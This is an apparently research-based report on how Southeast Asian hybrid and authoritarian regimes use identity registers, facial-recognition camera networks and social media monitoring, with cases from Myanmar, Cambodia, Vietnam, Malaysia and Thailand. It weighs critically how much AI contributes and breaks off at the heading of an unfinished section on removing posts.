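# AI and the cost of state surveillance in Southeast Asia's hybrid regimes

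## What is a hybrid regime, and why does it watch its citizens?

A hybrid regime is a political system that holds contested elections but gives those in power systematic advantages. Opposition parties campaign and sometimes win, but they face incumbents who can use the courts, broadcasters, police and state budget to their advantage. Several Southeast Asian countries fit this description, and their governments watch their citizens with facial recognition cameras, software that monitors social media, and surveillance systems bought from foreign suppliers. A surveillance system is the equipment, software, databases and staff that a state uses to collect, identify, interpret and act on information about people.

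Most governments could not pay enough staff to monitor a whole population when a person had to listen to each call, read each post and look at each photograph. AI models now do some of this work. If they make mass monitoring cheap, they could change regime stability, meaning the chance that a ruling group stays in power over a given period, whether the threat is an election, a protest, a coup or a rebellion. How large that change could be depends on the kind of government and what it wants the information for.

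### Between democracy and closed autocracy

The best-known account of hybrid regimes comes from the political scientists Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of Toronto, who coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002. Their original definition, reprinted in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*, describes regimes where people widely regard formal democratic institutions as the main route to power, but incumbents break the rules "so often and to such an extent" that the country falls short of the usual minimum standard for a democracy.

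Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, set a fairly high minimum for democracy. They require free, fair and competitive elections, full adult suffrage, broad civil liberties, and no unelected body, such as an army or a palace, with power over elected officials. They also require a reasonably level playing field, and call competition without one "real but unfair". A government can therefore count every ballot honestly and still fall short if it has spent the previous four years denying its opponents money and airtime.

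*Democracy Report 2026*, the yearbook of the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, defines a closed autocracy as a country without multiparty elections for the executive (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The next category up, electoral autocracy, has these elections but too little freedom of expression and association, or too little fairness in the voting, to count as a democracy. Most hybrid regimes fall into this category, but the match is loose. An electoral autocracy may hold multiparty elections that no opposition party could hope to win, while Levitsky and Way require an opposition that can seriously contest power.

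Incumbents write much of the unfairness into law long before polling day. The People's Action Party has dominated Singapore since 1959 under an electoral and legal framework it created. According to Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026), that framework allows some pluralism but limits the growth of opposition parties. *Eroding Electoral Integrity*, the introduction to a collection by the research group Asia Centre on Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar and Thailand, describes a long-term effort by elites to redesign electoral systems so that the results favour them.

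*The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way's 2020 update, gives two reasons why such rulers tolerate competition. Many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity to shut it down, and no alternative to multiparty elections has much legitimacy anywhere. Money and technology can strengthen weak coercive capacity. If a government tolerates its opponents partly because finding and following them costs too much, cheaper monitoring removes one of the constraints that keep the competition real. Money and technology are less able to remove the need for legitimacy, because even a ruler with perfect information about every citizen would still have to hold an election and appear to win it.

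### Where the Southeast Asian states stand

Three organisations rate nearly all of these countries every year, and their latest editions cover 2025. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), from the research arm of the Economist Group, scores countries out of ten on elections, the functioning of government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 country experts and sorts countries into four regime types. The American non-profit Freedom House awards up to 100 points across 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties; its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) explains the method, and its *Countries and Territories* lists the scores. The last column of the table below combines these ratings with the definition of a hybrid regime given above.

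| Country | EIU score and category | V-Dem type, from Nord and colleagues | Freedom House score and status | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | 6.97, flawed democracy | Electoral democracy | 73, Free | Democracy |
| Malaysia | 7.11, flawed democracy | Electoral democracy, possibly autocracy | 53, Partly Free | Hybrid, near democracy |
| Indonesia | 6.37, flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy, possibly democracy | 56, Partly Free | Hybrid, near democracy |
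| Philippines | 6.31, flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | 58, Partly Free | Hybrid |
| Thailand | 6.59, flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | 33, Not Free | Hybrid, with powerful unelected bodies |
| Singapore | 6.18, flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | Hybrid |
| Cambodia | 2.70, authoritarian | Electoral autocracy | 22, Not Free | Hybrid in form, nearly closed |
| Vietnam | 2.62, authoritarian | Closed autocracy | 20, Not Free | One-party state |
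| Laos | 1.71, authoritarian | Closed autocracy | 13, Not Free | One-party state |
| Myanmar | 0.96, authoritarian | Closed autocracy | 4, Not Free | Military rule |
| Brunei | Not rated | Not rated | 27, Not Free | Absolute monarchy |

No Southeast Asian country falls into EIU's "hybrid regime" category, which covers scores between four and six. Every state it rates in the region scores above six or below three. This matters less than it seems, because EIU's label marks a range of scores, while Levitsky and Way describe how incumbents hold on to power. Singapore scores 0.18 points above that range. EIU lists Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore among only five countries that have climbed from hybrid regime to flawed democracy since the index began, although Thailand dropped back for several years after its 2014 coup.

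The raters disagree most about Thailand. EIU moved it up the ranking because the opposition People's Party had secured commitments to constitutional reform from the government of Anutin Charnvirakul. Freedom House lowered its score, citing the Constitutional Court's removal of two successive prime ministers, in 2024 and 2025, as a sign that unelected institutions still dominate. Nord and colleagues class the country as a democratising autocracy. The raters agree on the facts. EIU also mentions the 2025 removal, the sixth since 2008, but gives it less weight. The court's repeated removal of prime ministers seems better evidence of where power lies than a promise of reform. Thailand does not fit neatly into competitive authoritarianism in the strict sense, which covers only civilian regimes, but it is a hybrid regime in the broader sense.

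Raters rank Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines in different orders. Freedom House puts the Philippines first and Malaysia last, while Nord and colleagues at V-Dem count only Malaysia as a democracy. The Philippines fell from 51st to 62nd in EIU's ranking (BusinessWorld, *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking*, 2026) but stayed in the same category. A fourth index, BTI, from Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, partly supports V-Dem on Indonesia and Malaysia. BTI's *A Delicate Balance* describes the election that made Prabowo Subianto president of Indonesia as the least fair since the 1998 transition, and records a gain for Malaysia under Anwar Ibrahim.

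These boundaries do not deserve much trust. Nord and colleagues mark Malaysia and Indonesia as countries that measurement error could have put in the wrong category. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write that the cut-offs between regime types are arbitrary and that countries in different categories may be quite similar. It is safer to treat the hybrid group as a stretch of a continuum, with Malaysia towards one end and Cambodia at the other.

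Cambodia has almost ceased to be a hybrid regime. Freedom House gives it 4 of 40 points for political rights, the same as Vietnam, and the two systems differ in little besides Cambodia's multiparty ballot. Nord and colleagues date the decline from 2015 and found that marginal losses each year added up to a substantial one over the decade.

Vietnam and Laos are not hybrid regimes, because a single party rules each country and no opposition may compete for government. Myanmar is not hybrid either, because its military could not lose the elections it staged from December 2025 into 2026. The junta, which seized power in a 2021 coup, banned criticism of its election plans before the first round of voting, and Freedom House cut the country's score by three points for the ban. These three states are still useful for comparison because they show how governments use the same tools when they do not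 risk losing an election. Myanmar's digital identity checks are the harshest example.

### What a government that must win elections wants to know

Countries in the middle of the scale change status more often than those at either end. Fewer than half of the countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005 still had that rating in 2025. Nineteen had dropped to Not Free, and nine had risen to Free and stayed there. More than 85 percent of the Free countries and 71 percent of the Not Free ones kept their status. These ratings track freedom and do not show who was in office. Many of the nineteen fell because an elected leader tightened his grip, which that leader would consider a success. A hybrid government has a real chance of either entrenching itself or losing power, and information about its citizens can affect both outcomes.

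Protest is the most urgent reason for these governments to watch their citizens. In September 2025 alone, International IDEA's *Asia and the Pacific* records, youth-led protests broke out in Indonesia, the Philippines, Timor-Leste, India and Nepal. According to EIU, Nepal's ban on 26 social media platforms set off a national uprising. Security forces killed at least 19 protesters, and the prime minister had to resign. A ban gives every user a grievance on the same day, whereas surveillance can let a government find, say, forty organisers a week before the march and deal with each one separately, through a warning, a tax inspection or a criminal complaint that most voters never hear about. This works less well when a protest has no organisers, or when they emerge only after it has begun.

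A government can also let people know that it is watching. The chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or protest because they believe they are watched. Because the effect depends on that belief, a camera that nobody monitors may deter people as well as one that is monitored. Nord and colleagues found media self-censorship growing in 39 countries over the past decade. But censorship and prosecution can produce self-censorship without any monitoring, and only studies of actual protests can show how much surveillance adds.

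Governments also use surveillance to learn what the public thinks, but fear makes people hide their views, especially in closed autocracies. A hybrid government gets a fairly honest reading at each election, but elections are years apart, and it may learn how unhappy voters are only when it loses. Monitoring social media lets it follow opinion between elections, such as which province is angry about fuel prices this week. Opinion polls do much the same job, usually with a more representative sample, but they don't give the government the names of the people who are angry. Monitoring sometimes makes a government more responsive, as when it drops a fee after a wave of complaints, but the government still has a record of who complained.

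Hybrid regimes also watch citizens to decide who should get favours. Subsidies, public jobs and road repairs win more votes when they go to undecided voters, so it helps to know who those voters are. Parties in democracies profile voters too, but the incumbent in a hybrid regime can combine campaign data with the state's records of identity cards, welfare payments and phone registrations, which the opposition cannot see. Each time the incumbent does this, it adds to its advantage over the opposition without having to arrest anyone.

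### From the camera to the arrest

Surveillance has five steps, whatever its purpose: collecting data, identifying people, interpreting what they say and do, deciding whom to act against, and enforcing the decision. At a demonstration outside a parliament, for example, the data come from cameras filming the crowd, phone companies' records of nearby handsets, and pictures that participants post themselves. Identification links a face, a handset or an account to a name, often using a watchlist, which is a list of people the system is set to find.

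Interpretation means working out what the named people were doing there. One was directing the march, another was selling drinks, and a third posted a slogan that might be a threat or a joke. Somebody then has to decide which of them matter, based partly on evidence and partly on politics, since detaining a popular student can start another demonstration. Enforcement requires police officers, prosecutors and judges, and in a hybrid regime the judges may occasionally refuse to cooperate.

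The steps run one after another, so the slowest one limits the whole process. A city that doubles its cameras gains little if the same twelve officers review the alerts. Those officers also have to deal with the system's mistakes. A false positive is an alert about a person or post that does not match what the system is looking for, and even an accurate system produces many of them when it scans a crowd for a few people. Suppose cameras check 200,000 faces a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, producing 200 false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist also walk past and the system catches all ten, about nineteen in twenty alerts are still wrong. An officer then has to sort them out, or a policeman has to stop the wrong person.

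Facial recognition mainly affects identification. People continued to do the work of interpretation for longer, because software that searches for keywords cannot tell a call to march from a complaint about one. Interpretation is the step that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, could change most. Most people use these models through the developer's own servers, where the developer can see what customers are doing and cut off their access. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. A police agency that has downloaded such a model can keep using it without anyone's permission.

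## What have facial recognition and digital identity checks done in Southeast Asia?

Police can identify someone by checking an identity card or by using software to compare the person's face with stored photographs. Southeast Asian governments have bought equipment for both, and officials and campaigners tend to call all of it AI. A card check handles one person at a time and requires an accurate list of names that the officer can search. Facial recognition can pick people out of a crowd without their knowledge, but only if a camera gets a usable image and the police already have a photograph to compare it with. The region's best-documented arrests happened in Myanmar, where most of the detailed accounts describe card checks.

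### From a paper archive to an arrest in Myanmar

Myanmar's military uses the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) to look for wanted people among travellers, hotel guests and, more recently, residents in their own homes. Because the country is under military rule, police can act on a match without worrying about an independent judge or the next election. Myanmar is therefore a poor guide to how far a hybrid regime would go, though it is useful for understanding how the parts of such a system work together.

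Myanmar began with a population register. In 2022 its Ministry of Immigration and Population started copying old paper records into a database that it said covered 52 million citizens, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025), an investigation by an independent news magazine. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, an analysis by Su Mon Thazin Aung of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, also gives 52 million, plus more than 13 million household files, but describes the individual records as biometric. The magazine's account is more convincing because it draws on an immigration officer who worked with the records. She said that the paper forms produced many errors and that staff often had to guess what was written.

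To improve the data, the ministry launched a campaign to scan the fingerprints, faces and irises of everyone over the age of ten. People who complete the process get a paper slip with a QR code and a ten-digit number. By mid-2025 at least a few million people had done so, but the ministry had published no recent count. The register may therefore hold many more names than faces, which would limit any plan to search it using camera images. A census in October 2024 was also incomplete, recording slightly over 32 million people and missing about 20 million.

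The military has been connecting other records to the register, including SIM card registrations, hotel guest lists, airport passenger data and conscription files, according to Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025). Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, says the military made every mobile user register again in March 2022 with an identity card number, an address and a photograph of their face. Thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state has left largely without such cards, lost phone service overnight. The identity check cut them off from relatives and from information about schools and clinics without anyone having to put them on a watchlist.

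Officials can use a register to arrest people once they mark who is wanted, and in Myanmar they still do much of this marking by hand. Su Mon Thazin Aung, citing someone in the local security industry, writes that the system is not yet fully integrated and that the authorities rely heavily on human intelligence and manually curated watchlists. The Spring Revolution Database, a group that has collected evidence of the military's crimes since 2024, puts the number of targets at about 50,000, according to Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system*. Fulcrum gives the same figure and describes the targets as people linked to the political opposition, civil disobedience and the resistance. Neither publication explains how the number was reached, but if it is roughly right, the military is looking for about one in every thousand people on its register.

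By 2023, officials were screening people against the register at passport offices and airports, and in March 2025 they began doing so on highways. A former medical student described to Frontier Myanmar a check of her bus near the city of Mawlamyine that May. A policeman sat at a table and entered details from passengers' identity cards into a tablet. She had quit her studies to join the Civil Disobedience Movement, the mass refusal to work or study under the junta, and was afraid he would find her name. The tablet had made it quicker to look up a name, but typing in each one was still slow. The driver's assistant later explained that checking everyone would have taken too long, so the policeman had picked out young men and women from regions where the resistance was strong.

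A police officer in Ayeyarwady Region said the same screening took place at hotels and guest houses. He had not used the new tool, but said colleagues called it the "fugitive arrest machine". In Mon State, BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* describes officials checking smart cards or registration numbers at bridges, city gates and roadside posts. The officials justified the checks as election security.

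A match can lead to arrest, or only to a ban on leaving the country. In August 2026 police checking passengers for a domestic flight at Tachileik airport, near the Thai border, found a woman whom the local police station had listed as a fugitive since 2024. They held her at the airport until soldiers came and drove her away, according to a person close to the airport quoted in DVB's *တာချီလိတ်လေဆိပ်၌ PSMS စနစ်ဖြင့် အမျိုးသမီး ၁ ဦးကို စစ်တပ်က ဖမ်းဆီး*. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes the case of a civil servant who had joined the disobedience movement and was checked at a bridge in the same town. An immigration officer scanned his card, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and told him he could not leave the country, but did not arrest him.

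By November 2026, the authorities were also checking people in their homes. A resident of Yangon's Thingangyun township described soldiers, police, immigration officers and local administrators entering houses, photographing everyone inside and comparing their identity cards and household lists with data on a tablet. People close to the administration told DVB that the teams were looking for striking civil servants, people connected to the resistance, people with warrants against them and anyone eligible for conscription. Such visits become more frequent whenever the army needs a new batch of conscripts. The teams now search for recruits and opponents in the same operation, so people who have never protested also have reason to fear the checks.

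### What the arrest figures count

Many accounts of the system cite 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day, but they disagree about where the arrests happened. Frontier Myanmar takes the figure from the news outlet Eleven Media and attributes it to checkpoints in Mandalay Region alone. Human Rights Myanmar presents it as a military claim about "fugitives" whose images matched the database, and names no region. DVB cites a pro-military outlet for a figure of over 1,600 and applies it to all the territory the military holds. The Mandalay version looks the most reliable, because BNI also found a statement by that region's police giving about 1,650 arrests, although the statement dates them to March and April. If the figure covers only one region, the national total must be higher, perhaps much higher.

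The total of 1,657 also includes alleged deserters from the army and police and people accused of ordinary crimes. The accounts give no breakdown, so the total doesn't show what share of the 50,000 political targets the police caught in the eleven weeks. The accounts also omit how many travellers were checked, how many were stopped by mistake and how many were later released, so the total can't be used to calculate a success rate or an error rate.

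The military would probably have caught some of these people without the screening system. It had many road checkpoints long before it equipped them with tablets. Tech Policy Press' *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* cites the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners' count of more than 30,426 political arrests in the five years after the coup, and highway screening began only in the fifth year. Estimating how many arrests the system added would require comparing similar checkpoints with and without it, but nobody outside the military seems to have the data.

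The system's most important effect is probably that any police officer with a connection can now act on a warrant issued in a distant town, without having seen the file or met anyone who knows the suspect. In May 2025 police at a checkpoint in Shan State reportedly arrested a university student because the database listed her as having financed terrorism three years earlier. She did not know about the entry, so she had no reason to avoid the checkpoint, and the officers would have had little reason to recognise her. A protest leader from Mandalay told BNI that junior officers also did not know who was who among the resistance members who entered the cities to help after the 2025 earthquake, but that an identity card number was enough to raise suspicion.

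*State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026), by ACLED, a group that collects data on armed conflicts, links the growth of surveillance to a rise in targeted arrests. Such arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, which the military controls tightly. This makes sense because a watchlist is of little use where the police cannot set up a checkpoint. But the rise came during a conscription drive, after an election and a change of military command. Each could have increased arrests on its own, so the timing alone does not show how much the software contributed, if at all.

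### How much of the Myanmar system is AI?

Human Rights Myanmar says the PSMS combines AI with digital identity cards and facial recognition, and can identify a person from an image of the face alone. A local security specialist told Su Mon Thazin Aung that automated matches of names, numbers and faces appeared to have supported the 1,657 arrests. But sources told Frontier Myanmar that, in practice, officials were manually checking personal details against the digitised register.

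Frontier's finding deserves the most weight for the spring of 2025 because it fits what passengers saw. The policeman on the road to Mawlamyine entered details from cards, and the officer at the Tachileik bridge scanned a card and entered a number. In DVB's 2026 account of the household checks, officials also typed in personal details, but the teams photographed residents too. They could be using those photographs to match faces, fill gaps in the register or just prove who was at home. Tech Policy Press mentions reports of iris scans at checkpoints, so some posts may have better equipment than others, and the software may have improved since 2025.

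The arrests therefore show that a government can catch people with a searchable register, a list of warrants and a policeman with a tablet. Police in richer countries have looked up names this way for decades. The arrests do not show that facial recognition works in Myanmar, let alone that an AI model decided who was dangerous. People decided that when they put names on the list, sometimes years earlier. Much of what observers have credited to AI may be the delayed effect of digitising paper records, and a government with good digital records has already had most of that benefit.

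Nobody has established who built the system, which makes its capabilities harder to judge. Khit Thit Media, a Myanmar news outlet, has reported Russian help, and DVB calls the software Russian-made. Others name the Chinese company Huawei. According to the Spring Revolution Database, the facial recognition and biometric data came from Huawei and an application came from Russia. Frontier could not confirm any of these accounts, and the junta has not commented.

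Corruption also limits the system. Brokers with official connections sell searches of the database to people who want to know whether the police are looking for them. A teacher in Yangon who had joined the disobedience movement paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about US$16, and learned that his record didn't mention his involvement, so he could travel without fear. The database had failed to flag him, and its contents had leaked to someone it was meant to catch. In Ayeyarwady, the immigration office refused to replace a man's lost identity card because the new database had no number for his grandfather, who had died in 1956. He paid an officer 250,000 kyat and had the card within a month, Frontier Myanmar found. Travellers in Mon State also complain of extortion at the checkpoints.

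The system does harm even when officials take bribes. The teacher had dreaded every checkpoint until he paid, and a person whose search does turn up a warrant may stop travelling altogether. A security adviser from an underground group told Frontier that anyone doing anti-junta work should avoid checkpoints as much as possible. Su Mon Thazin Aung argues that selective enforcement makes people afraid and careful well before the technology is complete. The interviews support her argument, but the people interviewed already had something to fear, so their accounts are little evidence of how everyone else behaves.

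### The cameras an elected government left behind

Myanmar had face-matching cameras before it had the PSMS. Human Rights Watch documented that the authorities switched on 335 cameras in eight townships of the capital, Naypyidaw, on 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the coup. The cameras were the first phase of a Safe City project, a package of networked cameras, recognition software and a command centre sold to police and city governments. The software scanned faces and licence plates and alerted officers to anyone on a wanted list. An official said Huawei supplied most of the equipment, but the company told Human Rights Watch that the recognition software was not its product.

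An elected government had ordered the project as a crime-fighting measure, without consulting the public. After the coup, the generals took control of the cameras, and within two weeks they had suspended the legal rules that required a court order for surveillance. Voters in a hybrid regime have to judge any such system by what the next government might do with it, as well as the present one.

Police in Myanmar have used cameras against opponents, but there is little public evidence of how often. Yangon had around 3,000 cameras at 1,000 locations before 2021. Su Mon Thazin Aung writes that the authorities have since arrested protesters after matching their faces with footage, but she doesn't say how many. Human Rights Myanmar repeats allegations that the system flagged members of ethnic minorities because of their clothing and that police then held them for weeks without charge. The group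 also fears that developers trained the software mostly on the faces of men from the Bamar majority, which would make it less accurate for women and minorities. That concern is reasonable, but nobody independent has tested the software.

### Phnom Penh's 487 cameras

Cambodia still holds multiparty elections in form, so its new camera network is a closer example of surveillance in a hybrid regime. On 16 June 2026 the Interior Ministry held a ceremony for a "Smart Police" project in Phnom Penh, funded by a China-led regional policing body. *Cambodia Deploys 487 AI-Powered Cameras in Phnom Penh* (2026), by the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, describes 487 cameras with software that recognises faces and reads licence plates, so that police can follow people and vehicles in real time. All the video goes to a new command centre meant to monitor the city continuously and speed up emergency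 responses. Interior Minister Sar Sokha said the project's purpose was to protect residents and foreign tourists.

It is unclear whether all of this was running on the day. The state agency wrote that Cambodia had "switched on" the network, but Kampuchea Thmey's *Phnom Penh to deploy facial recognition cameras under new security project* (2026) described the same event as the signing of an agreement under which the city would receive the cameras, with a command centre still to come. The installation may have been less advanced than the state agency reported, or Kampuchea Thmey's reporter may have been working from the text of the agreement. Both outlets mention promises to train Cambodian police and expand the network, which suggests that the buyers and the donor regard it as a first stage.

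Neither report gives any results. The government has not said how many people are on the watchlist, which offences can put someone there or how well the software works on Cambodian streets, and no figures on arrests or crime seem to have been published since the launch. The political risk is that police can use the same cameras to look for a pickpocket or an opposition organiser. An officer would only have to upload a photograph to the watchlist, with no new equipment to buy.

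An earlier police camera network in Phnom Penh had 200 cameras and was part of a $3 million equipment package from China's Public Security Ministry. The Phnom Penh Post's *CCTV network goes live in capital* quotes a police spokesman as saying that 200 were not enough and that the police expected 400 to 500 more for streets, parks and the homes of important people. The 2026 network is therefore new mainly in its software and command centre. Agence Kampuchea Presse says the 2026 network puts Phnom Penh among the region's more heavily monitored cities. That seems doubtful, because the city and the police in Kuala Lumpur run about twenty times as many cameras.

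Hanoi's camera network is closer in size to Phnom Penh's and has more routine uses. The city's police planned to have 261 AI cameras fully operational by 18 December 2025, replacing traffic police in watching for violations, according to VGP's *Ha Noi to install 261 AI surveillance cameras by December 18* (2025), a government report. The cameras also monitor crowds and recognise faces. The head of the Hanoi police told a meeting that the cameras could automatically identify wanted people and alert command centres, according to VnExpress' *AI-powered cameras poised to replace police on Hanoi streets by December*. He did not say how many people had been found this way. Traffic enforcement can justify the cameras to the public and the finance department, and once they are installed, police can use the same equipment to search for faces.

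### Kuala Lumpur's 10,000 cameras

Malaysia offers the closest look at facial recognition under a government that could lose an election. In January 2019 Kuala Lumpur City Hall (DBKL) said it had no facial recognition technology. A spokesman said in The Star's *DBKL* (2019) that it would need recognition software for the cameras and a database linking faces to personal details. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that in 2020 a federal minister wanted 5,000 cameras in the city's convenience stores, and the police chief said the cameras would help his officers trace alleged criminals by their faces.

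By April 2026 Kuala Lumpur's City Hall and the police had 10,000 cameras on roads and in public and commercial areas, all connected to one command centre. They had spent 500 million ringgit on the system since 2020, according to The Star's *10,000 CCTV cameras with enhanced tech installed in KL* (2026). The mayor said that once the system had scanned a suspect's face, the police could easily find that person anywhere in the city. The system can also track vehicles, flag behaviour it classes as suspicious and keep data for 60 days.

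Parts of the system are in use. Police officers sit in City Hall's command centre and watch the video alongside its staff. Near the Petronas Towers, loudspeakers warn tourists every ten minutes, in five languages, not to hire illegal photographers, and officials say facial recognition makes the photographers easier to identify and charge. Other parts were unfinished at the launch. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the police were still copying the system to their own headquarters and that links to the transport ministry were under discussion. Officials defend the system as protection against serious crime, but its use against illegal photographers shows how quickly it can extend to minor offences.

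The claims about results are weaker than they look, because news reports differ on what changed by 50 percent. The Star reported that the city's police chief, Fadil Marsus, said at the April press conference that the system had made the police about 50 percent more efficient at tackling crime. Malay Mail reported that he credited it with a 50 percent improvement in detecting suspects and investigating cases. A few days later, The Rakyat Post's *KL’s 10,000 AI-Powered CCTVs Cut Snatch Theft By More Than Half* (2026) cited the authorities as saying that overall reported crime had fallen by 50 percent. Police can handle cases faster while crime stays the same, and the chief did not explain how he measured efficiency.

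The Rakyat Post also gives a more precise figure, a 57.6 percent fall in snatch theft over 2025. City Hall did not announce that it had upgraded all the cameras with high-resolution facial recognition until April 2026. Some cameras probably had the technology earlier, since the police chief spoke of what it had already done for his officers, but the fall cannot be credited to the full upgraded network. Ordinary cameras and extra patrols could also have deterred thieves. The police have not published a comparison of districts that had facial recognition with similar ones that did not, which they would need to find out what the technology added.

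The national police chief still called the network effective in June, in The Star's *KL's 10,000 CCTV cameras an effective tool to support law enforcement* (2026). The system works partly through publicity. "If you think about doing crime in KL, don't," the minister for the capital, Hannah Yeoh, said when she presented it. Such a warning may deter thieves, but it can also discourage lawful protest.

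There are no reported cases of the Kuala Lumpur police using these cameras against demonstrators or the opposition. The police may not have done so, or outsiders may have been unable to check. Yeoh said the cameras raised no privacy issues because they were all in public places, but people also hold rallies in public places. Stratsea's *Is Malaysia Building Surveillance Faster Than It Can Govern?* (2026) points out that the network relies on identity data the government already holds. Malaysia's data protection law does not cover government agencies, and The Rakyat Post found no public rules on who may see the facial recognition data or who supervises its use. If an officer added an opposition organiser to the watchlist, the organiser would have no obvious way to find out.

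## How do Southeast Asian governments monitor social media?

Governments need very little equipment to start monitoring social media, because posts show people's opinions directly, often next to their names and photographs. With camera footage, police still have to work out who a person is and what they think. An officer with a phone can search Facebook or TikTok for a minister's name and read the results. Deciding which posts matter, proving who wrote them and taking the writers to court takes far more work than searching, and people still do most of it.

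Sriyai (2024), writing for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, compared ten Southeast Asian countries using expert ratings from the Digital Society Project for 2010 to 2023. Most became better able to filter the internet, shut it down and monitor social media, especially since 2015. Neither wealth nor type of government explained much of the difference between countries. Myanmar, ASEAN's poorest member in 2023, was rated higher than Singapore, the richest, for its ability to monitor social media. But these ratings are opinions, and outsiders see arrests more easily than software, so a government that arrests many people for their posts may look more technically capable than it is.

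### Who finds the posts?

The simplest method is a keyword search. Staff enter a name, slogan or hashtag and go through the results, or a program repeats the search every few minutes and saves the matches. The search covers only posts that the searcher's account can see, so it misses private messages and closed groups. It also misses the nicknames, misspellings and pictures that critics use to avoid naming their target. Because it returns posts by supporters as well as critics, someone has to read the results to tell them apart.

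In Thailand, volunteers do much of this reading. Section 112 of the Criminal Code, the lèse-majesté law, makes it a crime to insult the monarchy, and anyone can report a suspected insult to the police. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a legal aid group, counted 321 such cases against 291 people between July 2020 and June 2026. At least 171 of them, more than half, began with a report by a member of the public, according to figures reprinted in Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Political persecution* (2026). In February the group had traced 169 of the same 321 cases to such reports, so the true share may be higher. Some of the cases involve banners or speeches rather than online posts.

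Volunteers cost the state nothing, but they don't necessarily report the people it has most reason to fear. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (2026) reported that in August 2026 police charged a woman known as Kaseni over clips criticising politics and the monarchy, and that the complainant had a personal conflict with her. Powerful people also file complaints. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Thailand 2025* describes how a regional army commander brought lèse-majesté and computer crime charges against Paul Chambers, an American academic who studies the Thai military, over a promotional blurb for a seminar in Singapore.

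Police who find a post do not always know who wrote it. In July 2026 police in Myanmar opened a case under the Telecommunications Law to track down the owner of an account called "Paoh News-2", which had published details of bribery by the police chief of Shan State, according to the Myanmar Internet Project's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026). Governments try to prevent this problem by linking phones to people. In August 2025 Thailand's telecoms regulator introduced a rule requiring mobile companies to use biometric data to check who is registering a SIM card. In Myanmar's capital the authorities have begun recording the hardware addresses of civil servants' phones and computers to trace leaks.

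### Units that watch around the clock

Myanmar's military rulers have announced a committee to monitor the internet at least three times. In July 2026, they set up a new one to look for fake news, indecent content and political attacks 24 hours a day, Prachatai (2026) reported. Eight months earlier, the National Defence and Security Council had created a committee with much the same job, according to The Star's *Myanmar forms committee to take legal action against fake news* (2025). The junta had already ordered round-the-clock monitoring on 15 December 2023, according to ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar*. The later committees may have been the first one, renamed after changes at the top of the government.

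The 2023 order, which the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 (2024) published in translation, made a senior police officer the committee's secretary and gave the criminal police and the telecoms ministry posts below him. It required them to form a team of "technological experts", a phrase that could describe five people with laptops or five hundred with specialised software. Three announcements in under three years are good evidence that the generals want constant monitoring, but they show little about how well the generals can do it.

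Myanmar's Home Affairs Ministry told the public in June 2026 that it monitors social media 24 hours a day for "disinformation, misinformation, and politically hostile rhetoric". It is unclear how many people have been charged as a result. The English edition of the Myanmar Internet Project's report gives an official figure of more than 20,000 people charged with inciting terrorism over three years. A Burma News International story about the same report, *Digital Repression Persists Across Junta and Resistance-Controlled Areas in Myanmar, Report Finds*, gives a figure of more than 2,000 people arrested and charged for online activity.

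The lower figure is the safer one for online speech. The research group Data for Myanmar counted 2,029 people arrested for posts between the 2021 coup and September 2026, according to Radio Free Asia (2026). Its count covers a longer period than the ministry's, but the totals are of the same order of magnitude. The higher figure may be a translation error, or it may include people accused of terrorism for things they did offline.

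Some of the arrests were for minor posts. On 20 August 2026 police arrested a man from Yangon's Hlaingthaya district for a TikTok video that contrasted President Min Aung Hlaing looking down at floods from an aircraft in 2026 with Aung San Suu Kyi visiting flood victims by boat in 2015. They also charged a woman in Taunggyi for a critical comment on a Facebook post about a song honouring the president. A keyword search could have found her comment, but someone probably had to watch the video to understand its point. Radio Free Asia does not explain how the police found either one, and a neighbour's tip is as plausible as detection by a monitoring centre.

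The evidence of a dedicated unit is better for Thailand because it came from inside the government. In March 2025 an opposition lawmaker revealed official documents indicating that police and military units had run a "Cyber Team". Freedom House's *Thailand* lists the team's tasks as online harassment campaigns and cyberattacks against civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, which keeps count of the state's prosecutions.

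Governments are much vaguer about AI that reads posts than about AI cameras. Myanmar's Home Affairs Ministry has said that its most advanced checkpoints now combine database searches with AI facial recognition and biometric matching, which goes further than the card checks travellers described in 2025. The Myanmar Internet Project reports no such claim about social media. A tender or launch ceremony would show only that an agency wanted a tool. Showing that officers use it would take stronger evidence, such as leaked documents like those from Thailand, an insider's account, or a court file containing evidence the software produced. Groups that track prosecutions in Thailand, Cambodia and Myanmar describe complainants, police officers and phone searches, but do not say that AI found the posts. Language models could screen posts before officers read them, and could pick up slang and irony that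 keyword lists miss.

### Removing posts and drowning them out

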